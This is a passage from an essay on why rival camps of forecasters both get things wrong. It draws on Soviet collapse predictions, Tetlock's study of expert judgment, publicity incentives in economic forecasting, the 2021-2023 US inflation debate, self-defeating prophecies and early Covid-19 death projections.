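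Lipset and Bence illustrate this with two specialists writing in 1987. Archie Brown, a leading British scholar of Soviet politics, was hopeful. He thought Gorbachev might achieve a valuable reform, with some choice in elections and more room for markets, that changed the role of the party and the state without abandoning it. William Odom, a senior Soviet analyst in the US Army, was sceptical. He argued that real reform could not go far without changing the whole system, which was "the kind of change that Gorbachev cannot want". Odom thought that even if Gorbachev did want it, he had virtually no chance of controlling it, so he must be aiming at something smaller.

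Odom was right that fundamental change would escape Gorbachev's control, but he wrongly assumed that a man who had climbed to the top of the party would never risk that. Brown's forecast of moderate reform relied on the same assumption, because it required a leadership that could stop the changes where it chose.

Not everyone agreed. In a book that the political scientist Zbigniew Brzezinski edited in 1969, six of the fourteen contributors treated Soviet collapse as a serious possibility, though not an immediate one. In 1970 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik published *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, which pointed to stagnation and to nationalism among the non-Russian peoples. In 1980 the sociologist Randall Collins wrote that the Soviet Union was overextended and would lose the Baltic, Ukraine, the Caucasus and Central Asia once central power broke down. He had trouble getting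 the article into academic journals, and it appeared in a book of his own essays in 1986. The demographer Murray Feshbach had used Soviet data to show that infant mortality was rising and adults were dying younger, which was happening in no other industrialised country.

Not everyone missed the Soviet Union's economic trouble. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) questions the familiar charge that economists and the CIA failed to see where the Soviet economy was heading. According to Lipset and Bence, the conventional wisdom of the 1970s, which the CIA shared, put Soviet output at about 60% of American output, a figure that later evidence made untenable. But analysts could overestimate the size of the economy and still see that it was slowing down. They could also see the slowdown without expecting the state to fall apart.

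### How each camp explained its miss

After the Soviet Union fell, Tetlock noticed that almost everyone felt they had been right. Conservatives said the West had won the Cold War and Reagan had driven the Soviets to change. Liberals said the Soviet economy was crumbling and the same thing would have happened without Reagan.

Neither explanation follows from what the camps had said in 1984. Conservatives had believed that the Soviet system wouldn't change, and then claimed to have changed it. Liberals had feared that Reagan would make Soviet leaders more repressive, and then said he had made little difference. Both explanations also depend on what would have happened if Jimmy Carter had beaten Reagan in 1980, which nobody observed.

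Tetlock calls this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", a situation in which people draw the same lesson whatever happens. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) describes it as having no feedback and no correction. If the Kremlin had cracked down instead, both camps could have kept their theories. Conservatives could have said that totalitarian systems never change, and liberals that Reagan had provoked the crackdown.

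Suppose that in 1984 liberals and conservatives had each put the chance of radical reform from above at 5%, while a third group had put it at 20%. Both camps should then have taken the reform as evidence favouring the third group over both of them by a factor of four, and as no evidence for either camp over the other. In the real debate, each camp took the outcome as a victory over the other, and people such as Amalrik and Collins, who had come closest, hardly figured in it.

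*The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* reports that experts also tended to protect their theories by calling a wild miss a near miss that one small change would have turned into a hit. Tetlock heard similar defences from experts on the Iraq war, who said that it had almost gone their way, that theirs had been the right mistake to make, or that time would prove them right. Such excuses can be true, as with Amalrik, who was only a few years out. They become a problem when a forecaster accepts them for misses but never asks whether the hits were equally close to going wrong.

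Scholars of the Soviet Union also fought over the result. In 1990 Brzezinski attacked the "revisionist" scholars of the 1960s and 1970s, who had rejected the idea of totalitarianism. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Perils of Russia-Watching* sums up the charge against Brown and others, that they were taken in by Soviet propaganda. Lipset and Bence partly support Brzezinski and judge the totalitarian model the most fruitful of the available theories. The National Interest's *The Modernizing Imperative* instead blames the totalitarian model for the failure, because the model led scholars to study little beyond the party's top bodies and to compare communist countries only with one another.

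Kirkpatrick took totalitarianism to mean that the Soviet system would last, while Brzezinski wrote as early as 1970 that the system's rigidity might lead to "political disintegration". Because the theory of totalitarianism produced both forecasts, its supporters could have claimed success whichever came true.

### Can anyone spot a shared premise in time?

The easiest objection is that the explanation is empty. Whenever two forecasts fail, both forecasters must have believed that the actual outcome would not happen, so a critic can always find a shared belief to blame. The explanation has content only if the shared premise is more than a denial of the outcome and dropping it would have changed both forecasts. The belief that energy use follows GDP passes this test, because it can be checked separately and dropping it lowers the forecasts. The belief that the Soviet state would survive does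 much worse, because it is almost the forecast itself. Odom's premise about what a party leader would risk is more useful, since it explains why people expected the state to survive.

Hindsight also makes the failed assumption look easier to find than it was. Any two camps share thousands of assumptions, and nearly all of them hold. Both sides of the energy debate assumed that the United States would not fight a nuclear war before 2000, and they were right. Someone who predicted every year from the Soviet Union's founding in 1922 that it would collapse within five years would have been wrong until the mid-1980s.

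Even so, some people at the time did identify the premises that later failed. In the late 1970s, analysts at the California Energy Commission noticed that nearly every home in the Sacramento valley already had an air conditioner. They correctly concluded that electricity demand for cooling could not keep growing as before, since few households would buy a second system. They succeeded by asking what people used the electricity for, which a trend line doesn't show.

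It is much easier to know that a premise may fail than to know when or how. Before 1973, Shell's planners had considered that a few oil-producing countries might use their growing power over the market, but Craig and colleagues stress that nobody could have been certain the embargo would come, let alone in which year. Amalrik named the right weaknesses but expected violence and anarchy, whereas the transition of 1989 to 1991 was peaceful by comparison. Anyone who doubts a premise should therefore widen the range of the forecast before replacing it with a confident forecast of the opposite.

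Looking for shared premises takes deliberate effort, partly because forecasters seldom revisit their old work, according to *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling*. EUISS's *What we got wrong*, an EU research institute's review of failed predictions, advises teams to check their assumptions together, but that helps only if someone on the team doesn't share them. Craig and colleagues recommend independent studies by groups with different worldviews. This is better, but the dozens of energy forecasts from the 1970s show that many groups can share one premise.

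A more mechanical check is to ask what each camp would have to take back. It resembles a habit that Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, calls self-subversion, a phrase he borrows from the economist Albert Hirschman. A self-subverting liberal would concede that the Soviet Union might still exist if Reagan had never been president, and a self-subverting conservative would concede that it might have fallen apart anyway. Tetlock applies the habit to the past, but it can also work on a live dispute:

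1. Write down each camp's forecast and its reasons.
2. Look for a claim, X, that both sets of reasons need and neither camp defends. Good places to look are the quantities that a model holds constant and the objections of people whom both camps ignore.
3. Suppose that X is false, and list what each camp would have to retract.
4. Compare the lists. If only one camp has to retract anything important, X is part of the existing dispute. If both would lose their main forecast, give X its own probability and make a separate forecast for the case in which it fails.

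In the Soviet debate of 1987, the shared assumption could be that no Soviet leader will start changes that the party cannot control. If that is false, Brown has to retract the forecast of a reform that leaves the party and the state with a changed but central role. Odom has to retract the conclusion that Gorbachev only wants to revive the old system, and conservatives who agree with Kirkpatrick have to retract the claim that the system will reproduce itself. Even the fear liberals had in 1984 weakens, because they assumed that leaders under pressure would tighten their grip.

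But Odom's warning still holds: if Gorbachev did want fundamental change, he would almost certainly lose control of it. A reader in 1987 could therefore have forecast a breakdown from Odom's published argument, even though Odom did not expect one.

The procedure cannot determine how likely that breakdown was. To estimate it, the reader could have weighed Feshbach's health data and Randall Collins's argument about the republics against the fact that every earlier Soviet leadership had kept control. Someone who estimated a 10% chance would still have thought a breakdown unlikely, but would have had a reason to think beforehand about who would end up with the Soviet nuclear weapons.

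This shared assumption is also easier to pick out now than it was then. In 1987 a careful reader might have listed a dozen, including that the army would stay out of politics and that the Warsaw Pact would hold, without knowing which deserved most attention. The reader would have had to keep the list open and recheck each assumption as Gorbachev's reforms went further than Brown or Odom had thought he would allow.

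## The view that attention rewards confident, one-sided forecasters

The people whose forecasts about the Soviet Union came closest, such as Andrei Amalrik and the sociologist Randall Collins, hardly figured in the public debate. That suggests a second explanation of why both camps miss. A better forecast may exist, but few people hear it because editors, producers and audiences prefer forecasters who sound certain and tell a simple story. Confident optimists and confident pessimists therefore get much more attention than people who expect something in between or who give odds.

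If the camps come from the two ends of a range of opinion, the outcome should usually fall between their forecasts, and quieter forecasters should be more accurate than either camp. But when everyone shares a false premise, the quieter forecasters miss too, and in the same direction, as happened with American energy forecasts in the 1970s. Randall Collins's forecast is also hard for the attention view to explain, because it was bolder than either camp's, and editors who simply wanted boldness would have printed it.

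The view is right only if confident experts with one big idea both forecast worse and get more attention than cautious ones.

### Tetlock's test of experts

The main evidence on accuracy is Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Over almost twenty years, starting in the mid-1980s, Tetlock collected anonymous forecasts from 284 people whose work involved some forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, put the total at about 28,000 predictions.

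A standard question offered three possible outcomes. In his book review *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Jason Collins gives the example of economic growth, which could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three, so 2, 7 and 1 meant chances of 20%, 70% and 10%. Tetlock scored each person over many such forecasts.

Experts got one score for calibration and another for discrimination, which was higher when they gave high chances to things that happened and low chances to things that did not. Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones, so her discrimination score is zero.

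Tetlock compared the experts with an imaginary dart-throwing chimpanzee, which gives every outcome the same one-in-three chance. The average expert did only slightly better. A simple rule that predicted more of the same did slightly better than the average expert, and formal statistical models did much better. The experts clearly beat only a group of Berkeley undergraduates, who did terribly. Neither years of experience nor working in one's own field made a difference to accuracy. Experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

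The chimpanzee comparison is a little unfair to the experts. Jason Collins cites Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock asked hard questions and had already removed the silly answers. If Tetlock had also asked whether the economy would grow by a million per cent, the experts would have easily beaten the chimpanzee. The experts also had nothing at stake, and many probably answered without much thought. Neither point excuses them for doing worse than the rule that predicted more of the same, because a busy expert could have used that rule too.

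### Hedgehogs and foxes

The averages hid a large difference between two kinds of expert. Tetlock named them after the Greek poet Archilochus's line, taken up by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. A hedgehog explains most events with one big idea, sets aside what does not fit, and likes the words "certain" and "impossible". A fox combines many small ideas from different sources, often changes direction in the middle of an argument, and is happy to say "maybe".

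Foxes, who draw on many ideas, beat hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, on both calibration and discrimination. According to Gardner and Tetlock, hedgehogs did clearly worse than random guessing, while foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the rule that predicted more of the same, though not by much.

Foxes also learned more from surprises. When events went against an expert, Tetlock used the odds the expert had stated beforehand to calculate how much the expert's confidence should have changed. Foxes made about 59% of that change and hedgehogs 19%. If they should have cut their confidence from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have cut it to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in the theory that had just failed.

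Tetlock calls some experts boomsters, who expected growth and technology to keep making life better, and others doomsters, who expected shortages and collapse. He could tell almost nothing about an expert's accuracy from this outlook, or from their politics, qualifications or access to secret information. Only their style of thought mattered much. His hedgehogs included libertarians, socialists, boomsters and doomsters. By this description, Julian Simon looks like a boomster hedgehog and Paul Ehrlich like a doomster hedgehog.

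Hedgehogs in opposing camps tend to make opposite mistakes. Their extreme errors cancelled out when averaged, so the hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes'. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, whereas the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Someone who averaged the forecasts of many boomsters and doomsters would therefore have done quite well, while someone who picked the most convincing of them would probably have done badly.

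The usual excuses for a miss did not account for the hedgehogs' poor scores. The foxes still scored better when Tetlock penalized mistakes on the side of caution less. Later events could prove at most a few hedgehogs right, because their big ideas were incompatible.

In a response to Gardner and Tetlock, the finance professor John Cochrane made a better case for hedgehogs, the forecasters who stick to a few principles. Most of Tetlock's questions were about what would happen. Economists spend more of their time on conditional forecasts, such as what a tax rise would do to employment, and Cochrane trusts hedgehogs to make those. His example is Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down and would end in stagnation with high prices. Friedman was right, but Cochrane chose him decades later, and a listener in 1968 would have needed a way to tell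 him from the hedgehogs who were wrong.

Foxes can err by seeing too many outcomes as likely. In one exercise Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up. He then divided the possible answers into detailed stories about elections, a referendum in Quebec and the economy, and asked for the chance of each. Only one of the stories could come true, so the chances should have added up to 100%. On average they added up to 158%, and for the foxes to 209%, presumably because a fox can imagine how almost any story might come true. After the experts had scaled their numbers back to 100%, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

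### Who gets the airtime

Tetlock found that the confident pundits the media seek out are, on average, clearly worse forecasters than the boring ones who say "on the one hand, on the other hand". He describes a producer choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia. Most producers would book the one who is sure that fundamentalists will stage a coup within a couple of years, rather than the one who explains what makes the country unstable and what holds it together, and thinks that little will change.

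Causation could also run the other way, if experts who appear often learn to leave out their doubts. In either case, the audience would hear an unrepresentative sample.

The economist Robin Hanson, who also responded to Gardner and Tetlock, thinks audiences mostly want something other than accuracy from pundits. He says people enjoy clever commentary, quote the same few names to show that they are well read, and like to side with someone impressive whose position is easy to grasp. A reporter told him that a large media firm in Washington dropped a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers were not interested.

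Institutions can be just as indifferent to accuracy. During the Second World War the future Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow found that the US army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless, and warned his superiors against using them. They told him the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

### How publicity can pull forecasts apart

Tetlock's experts gained no publicity from their anonymous answers, so the hedgehogs presumably believed their forecasts. Forecasters who are not overconfident might still publish extreme forecasts if they benefited from doing so. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) showed how this could happen even if all forecasters privately agreed.

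In their model, every forecaster knows the true chance of each outcome and also knows what the others are publishing. Employers pay for accuracy and for publicity. A forecast that lands far from the result costs the forecaster some pay. A forecast that hits the result exactly wins publicity, which the forecaster has to share with everyone who made the same call. Someone who publishes the value x can expect to earn

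w − c(m − x)² + b·p(x)/n(x)

Here w is basic pay, m is the average of the possible outcomes, p(x) is the chance that x happens and n(x) is the number of people forecasting x. The number c measures how much the employer cares about accuracy, and b measures how much it cares about publicity.

If forecasters share the same beliefs and their employers care only about accuracy, they all publish the same best estimate. If employers care only about publicity, each forecaster weighs the chance of being right against the number of people who would share the prize. Forecasters leave crowded values for less crowded ones until the chance of being right, divided by the number sharing the prize, is the same everywhere. The forecasts then spread out in proportion to the true chances, and readers see disagreement among people who all believe the same thing. When employers care about both, the forecasts cluster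 more tightly around the average than they would for publicity alone.

In an invented example, sixteen forecasters agree that next year's growth has a 30% chance of being low, a 40% chance of being middling and a 30% chance of being high. If they are rewarded only for accuracy, all sixteen predict middling growth. If instead those who are right share a fixed amount of attention, about five predict low growth, six middling and five high.

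Suppose the press also finds correct extreme calls more interesting, so that each earns 200 units of attention and a correct middle call earns 100. The forecasters now settle at six low, four middle and six high. Each low forecaster has a 30% chance of receiving a sixth of 200, an average of 10. Each middle forecaster has a 40% chance of receiving a quarter of 100, also an average of 10. Nobody gains by switching. A middle forecaster who moved to "low" would share the 200 with six others and average about 8.6, and a low forecaster who moved to "middle" would average 8.

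| Outcome | True chance | Forecasters if only accuracy pays | If those who are right share the attention | If extreme calls also earn double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Middle | 40% | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| High | 30% | 0 | 5 | 6 |

Twelve of the sixteen forecasters now publish an extreme forecast, although all of them think the middle outcome is most likely. If a television programme invites one low and one high forecaster, both will be wrong 40% of the time. The rest of the time, one of them will be right and will probably be invited back the next year.

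The double reward for extreme calls is an addition to the original model, in which published forecasts never spread more widely than the true odds. The closest idea in the paper is what Laster and colleagues call the Rolodex hypothesis, that reporters who need a gloomy or cheerful quote call an economist who is always gloomy or always cheerful, whether or not that person's forecasts come true.

Laster and colleagues tested their model on 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth that 129 organisations published in the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators between 1976 and 1995. Industrial companies such as Ford and DuPont, which need forecasts for their own planning, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points. Independent consultants, who need to attract clients, differed by an average of 0.82 points.

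Over the whole period, the consensus (the published average forecast) was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records. Four firms beat it between 1977 and 1986, but none of them did so between 1987 and 1995. Most forecasters could therefore have improved their accuracy by copying the consensus, but many regularly chose forecasts far from it.

This pattern fits the incentive argument, but consultants who overrated their own judgement would produce it too, and Laster and colleagues call their evidence indirect. The type of employer explained only about a tenth of the variation in how far forecasts differed from the consensus. Publicity probably affects pundits more than these economists, because no newsletter scores pundits' forecasts at the end of the year.

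### US inflation, 2021 to 2023

US prices began rising quickly in 2021, as the economy reopened after the first Covid lockdowns. One camp of economists called the inflation "transitory". They blamed broken supply chains and sudden shifts in what people bought. Carmakers, for example, could not get enough computer chips, and car prices rose until they could. These economists expected inflation to fade as supply recovered, without a jump in unemployment.

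The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, took a similar view at first. Its projections in the summer of 2021 showed no rise in interest rates until 2023, and then only to between 0.5% and 0.75%, according to *Inflation was tamed, not 'transitory'* (Star Tribune, 2024, reprinted from The Economist).

The other camp blamed excessive government stimulus and an overheated economy. Its best-known member was Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury Secretary. In a June 2022 speech quoted in Hiltzik (2022), Summers said containing inflation would take five years of 6% unemployment, two years of 7.5% or one year of 10%.

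Cooper (2024) explains that Summers assumed 5% unemployment would only hold inflation steady, and that lowering inflation would take higher unemployment. His three options therefore involve the same total unemployment above 5%, spread over different periods: one point for five years, two and a half points for two years, or five points for one year.

Neither forecast matched what happened. Inflation on the Fed's preferred measure reached nearly 7% in the second quarter of 2022, according to *What Does the Beveridge Curve Tell Us* (Figura and Waller, 2024). The Fed raised its interest rate from about zero to more than 5% in 14 months. By November 2023 inflation had fallen to about 2.6%, and unemployment had stayed below 4% while rates were rising, The American Prospect reported. The transitory camp had underestimated how high inflation would go and how far interest rates would have to rise.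 Summers had correctly predicted inflation but overestimated how many jobs would be lost in ending it.

### The less heard forecast

In July 2022, Fed economist Andrew Figura and Fed governor Christopher Waller published a forecast that came closer. In *What does the Beveridge curve tell us*, they responded to a paper by Summers, Alex Domash and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund.

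Both papers used the Beveridge curve, which plots job vacancies against unemployment. Employers usually have many vacancies when unemployment is low and few when it is high. In early 2022 about 7% of jobs were vacant, an extraordinarily high rate, and most economists thought it had to fall before wage and price growth would slow. Blanchard, Domash and Summers pointed out that since the 1950s vacancies had never fallen far without a large rise in unemployment.

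Figura and Waller started from the flows of people in and out of work. Each month a share s of employed people become unemployed, and a share f of unemployed people find a job. Unemployment settles where the two flows balance, at a rate of s/(s + f). The share who find a job depends on the number of vacancies per unemployed person, V/U:

f = a(V/U)^σ

The number a measures how easily workers and jobs match up, and σ measures how much extra vacancies help. Figura and Waller estimated σ at 0.3 using data from 2009 to 2019. With that value, halving the number of vacancies per unemployed person makes each of them only about 19% less likely to find a job in a given month, since an applicant with two firms competing for them loses little if one gives up.

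They then calculated what would happen if the vacancy rate fell from 7% to 4.6%, its level before the pandemic. In the simplest version, unemployment rose by 0.58 points. A fall of the same size from 4.6% raised unemployment by more, 1.27 points, because it removed about half of the vacancies instead of a third. A rate of 4.6% was much more typical of earlier strong labour markets, so past recessions were a poor guide to 2022. Under most of their other assumptions, unemployment rose by about one point or less, which would leave it below 5%.

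The forecast depended on layoffs staying low. If the job-loss rate rose by half, as it did in the 2007 to 2009 recession, unemployment would rise by at least 3.2 points. Figura and Waller thought this unlikely, because firms mostly lay people off when demand for workers is weak, and a vacancy rate of 4.6% would still be high by historical standards. They admitted that vacancies had never fallen so far without a recession, but argued that the labour market had never been in such a state before.

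Blanchard, Domash and Summers replied within days. Treasury & Risk's *Is a ‘Soft Landing’ Plausible at This Point?* (2022) quotes them as saying the paper contained "misleading conclusions, errors, and factual mistakes". They found its argument "entirely unconvincing" and repeated, citing the historical record, that vacancies were very unlikely to return to normal without a major rise in unemployment. Mongey, an economist quoted by the Minneapolis Fed, answered that vacancies had never been so high relative to unemployment in that record.

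Figura and Waller's forecast was close to what happened. By August 2023 the vacancy rate had fallen by more than 20% from its peak, while unemployment had risen by 0.2 percentage points. Their updated model implied a rise of 0.6 points, and they attributed the difference to a small fall in layoffs. *US job openings and unemployment* (2024), a July note from the investment firm Payden & Rygel, reports that the vacancy rate fell from 7.4% to 4.9% while unemployment rose by only half a point.

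The inflation case supports the attention view in part. Summers had offered three combinations of unemployment rate and duration, but the most dramatic number got the most attention. The Economist mentioned only that unemployment might have to reach 10%. When an interviewer for Semafor asked why a year of 10% unemployment had not been necessary, Summers objected that the slack could have taken several forms. He had also sometimes given odds. Fortune (2023) reported that in September 2022 he put the chance of a recession at 75%. No recession came, so that forecast has a poor Brier score of 1.125, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

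The soft-landing forecast was also in public view, though. Waller was a Fed governor, Fed chair Jerome Powell was promoting the same idea, and Figura and Waller noted that most professional forecasters also expected unemployment to rise only modestly.

The 2021 miss fits the attention view even less well. A former Fed policymaker recalls, in a book from the Hoover Institution, that virtually all private forecasters in the first half of that year expected the inflation to pass. These forecasters were the sober majority, so their error looks more like the result of a shared assumption than of attention to confident, one-sided voices. Careful forecasters have been wrong in other fields too. Superforecasters, who have a proven record of unusually accurate short-range probabilistic forecasts, badly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

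### How each camp claims credit

In November 2023 the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz announced that those who had called inflation transitory had been right. In *A Victory Lap for the Transitory Inflation Team* (2023), he argued that higher interest rates could not produce computer chips, so the Fed deserved no credit for cheaper cars. He thought the rate rises had probably kept housing costs up by discouraging building and pushing would-be buyers into renting. Two months later, in The American Prospect (2024), he conceded that the return to normal had taken a little longer than hoped.

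The other camp had already claimed victory. National Review's *'Team Permanent' (Mostly) Won the Inflation Debate* (2023) complained that nobody had defined "transitory" or "permanent" at the start. If any inflation that eventually ends is transitory, so was the great inflation of 1965 to 1982.

The Economist called the diagnosis a draw, relying on an estimate by economists at the insurer Allianz. They attributed 55% of the fall in inflation to recovering supply chains, 20% to the Fed's restraint of demand, and 25% to the public's belief that the Fed would not let inflation get out of control. On policy, The Economist thought the transitory camp had lost outright, because the interest rates the Fed had planned in 2021 would have been disastrous. Advocates of the soft landing also claim to have won. Figura and Waller wrote in 2024 that the labour market had borne out their prediction, and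 the historian Adam Tooze, in *Team transitory or team soft-landing?*, agreed that Waller had been proved right.

Economists still disagree about what caused the inflation, so later research has not settled who deserves the credit. Bernanke and Blanchard (2025), in *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, found that most of the surge came from shocks to prices rather than an overheated labour market. This supports the transitory camp, which Blanchard had opposed in 2022. Giannone and Primiceri, in *The Drivers of Post-Pandemic Inflation*, found that the main cause was unexpectedly strong demand, which supports Summers. Dynan and Wilcox (2026), in *The COVID era inflation surge*, blame excess demand when supply could not expand. Inflation has since risen again, and Krugman (2026), in *On Inflation, Trump Snatched Defeat from the Jaws of Victory*, blames tariffs and the Iran war. He fears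 that this time it may take a recession to bring inflation down.

Summers has a different defence. BNN Bloomberg reported that he told Bloomberg the slowdown did not make the fears of inflation unwarranted, because people had taken those fears seriously and the Fed had tightened more than expected. *‘I’ve got to give the Fed credit,’ Larry Summers says* (Anstey, 2024) reports his later view that the Fed hit a "low point" in 2021 but did enough in the end.

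The defence may work for the warning about inflation, which was a forecast of what would happen if the Fed did too little. It does not work for the unemployment estimate, which was a forecast of how high unemployment would have to rise to bring inflation down. The Fed brought inflation most of the way down without unemployment rising that high.

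## The view that people act on forecasts and so change the outcome

Summers's defence of his inflation warning relies on the third explanation of why both camps miss, that people act on forecasts and so change the outcome. A warning may frighten people into preventing the disaster, which makes the warning look exaggerated. Things may also go worse than the optimists predicted because their reassurance made people careless.

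### Prophecies that defeat or fulfil themselves

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton raised the problem in a 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of social action. One of his examples was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would concentrate in fewer hands while the masses became poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised partly because of it, and their unions slowed the process Marx had described.

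In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. In the article's opening parable, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is sound until a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. They queue to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton added that the prophet will then cite the result as proof of having been right from the start. A footnote describes the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", which leads people to act in ways that stop it from coming true.

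This explanation depends on self-defeating forecasts, which cause people to act in ways that make the forecast wrong. A self-fulfilling forecast turns out right, so it cannot explain why both camps miss.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Suppose a new disease reaches a country, and people are more careful when they believe a forecast of more deaths, so that the death toll is 2.0 million minus 0.8 times the published forecast.

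The pessimists forecast 2.0 million deaths and the optimists forecast 0.4 million. If the public believes the pessimists, people stay at home and 0.4 million die. If the public believes the optimists, people carry on almost as usual and 1.68 million die. In both cases, the forecast people believed is off by more than a million because they acted on it. If half the country believes each camp, people on average act on a forecast of 1.2 million and 1.04 million die, so both forecasts are wrong.

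Only one forecast, called the self-consistent forecast, comes true when everybody believes it. This forecast, F, has to equal the number of deaths that result from that belief, so F = 2.0 − 0.8F, which gives 1.8F = 2.0 and F ≈ 1.11 million.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that under fairly general conditions there is a forecast that stays correct after people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani used the example of a commodity's market price, and Herbert Simon used election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that such a forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

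A graph shows why this works for a single quantity. The forecast runs along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 2 million, and the two are equal along the diagonal. An unbroken line showing the outcome of each forecast starts on or above the diagonal, because the outcome cannot be below 0, and ends on or below it, because the outcome cannot exceed 2 million. The line must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point comes true. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from topology, which also covers many quantities at once.

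If a government orders a lockdown only when the forecast is above 1 million deaths, there may be no forecast that comes true. For example, if 0.4 million people would die with a lockdown and 2 million without one, a forecast of 1 million or less leads to 2 million deaths, and a higher forecast leads to 0.4 million. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a related problem in a model of trade under uncertainty. A correct public prediction might not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it used only a very narrow class of data.

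*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that forecasters can be accurate on average, even with sudden jumps, if they have many trials to learn from and can choose between forecasts at random. In the lockdown example, a forecaster could publish exactly 1 million three times out of eight and slightly more than 1 million the other five times. Deaths would average 1 million, matching the average forecast, but each forecast would miss by at least 0.6 million. Perdomo stresses that forecasts that are accurate in this sense can still be poor.

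An accurate forecast can also do more harm than a wrong one. In the first example, publishing the self-consistent forecast leads to 1.11 million deaths, while publishing a forecast of 2.0 million deaths leads to 0.4 million. A health official who mainly wants to save lives has a reason to publish the higher figure, at least until people notice that the official's forecasts are always too high.

### Why rival camps rarely find it

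The 1954 proofs show that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would have to know how people react, including how much they will believe the forecast. If the forecaster in the first example publishes 1.11 million but people react only half as strongly as expected, about 1.56 million die.

Rival camps make accurate forecasting harder, because the forecast that would prove right for one camp depends on what the other publishes. If people act on the average of two forecasts and the optimists publish 0.4 million, the pessimists must publish 1.31 million to be right. If the optimists publish 2.0 million instead, the pessimists must publish 0.86 million. Each camp needs to know the other's forecast before it can work out its own, and neither can be sure how the public will weigh the two.

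A forecaster who corrects each miss by publishing the last outcome as the next forecast can take a long time to reach the self-consistent forecast, or never reach it. In the first example the forecasts run 2.0, 0.4, 1.68, 0.66 and 1.48 million, and slowly settle towards 1.11 million. If people react more strongly, so that each extra million in the forecast prevents 1.2 million deaths, the self-consistent forecast is 0.91 million. A forecaster who starts close to that, at 1.0 million, goes on to 0.8, 1.04, 0.75 and 1.10 million, and the swings keep growing. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 study by the economist Rothschild in which a farm price never settled if the public forecasts were imperfect.

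Palacio-Vera's own model includes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be crowded, and "trackers", who copy what they expect others to do, like the bank's depositors. If there are enough hermits and people learn from their mistakes, a correct public forecast is still possible, even when the forecaster does not know how many people will believe it. But learning takes time, and in a new epidemic governments have to decide within days.

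### Covid-19 in spring 2020

On 16 March 2020, when the world had recorded 6,470 deaths from Covid-19, a team at Imperial College London published its ninth report on the disease, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). The team simulated the spread of the virus from person to person in homes, schools, workplaces and the wider community, assuming that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die. The team estimated that if nobody did anything, the virus would infect 81% of the population and kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

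The forecast of 2.2 million deaths assumed no control measures and no change in people's behaviour, which Ferguson and colleagues called "unlikely". They thought it highly likely that people would change their behaviour even without orders. They estimated that the best package of milder measures, lasting three months for most people and four for those over 70, would still leave about 250,000 dead in Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States. Stricter measures would cut British deaths to between 8,700 and 98,000 over two years, depending on the package and how early the government acted. But the stricter measures would have to continue, on and off, until a vaccine arrived, which could take 18 months or more.

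A day later the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis complained in *A fiasco in the making* (2020), an essay on the health news site STAT, that governments lacked reliable evidence on how many people had caught the virus. Science-Based Medicine's *This would translate to about 10,000 deaths* reproduces the calculation that made the essay notorious. If 0.3% of infected people died and 1% of Americans caught the virus, about 10,000 Americans would die.

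Ioannidis denies that this was a forecast. He and two colleagues later wrote that the essay had set out two extreme scenarios, 10,000 deaths in the United States and 40 million deaths, to show how little anyone knew. Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair* makes the same defence. It is partly fair, because the calculation starts with an "if". But Ioannidis had called the 0.3% fatality rate a "mid-range guess", which does not sound like an extreme. The 40 million was also a worldwide figure, so the two scenarios did not give a range for American deaths.

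| US deaths from Covid-19 | Number |
|---|---|
| Ioannidis, if 1% of Americans caught the virus | about 10,000 |
| Ferguson and colleagues, with the best package of milder measures | 1.1–1.2 million |
| Ferguson and colleagues, if nobody did anything | 2.2 million |
| Actual deaths by the end of June 2020 | about 122,700 |
| Actual deaths by 2022 | more than 1 million |

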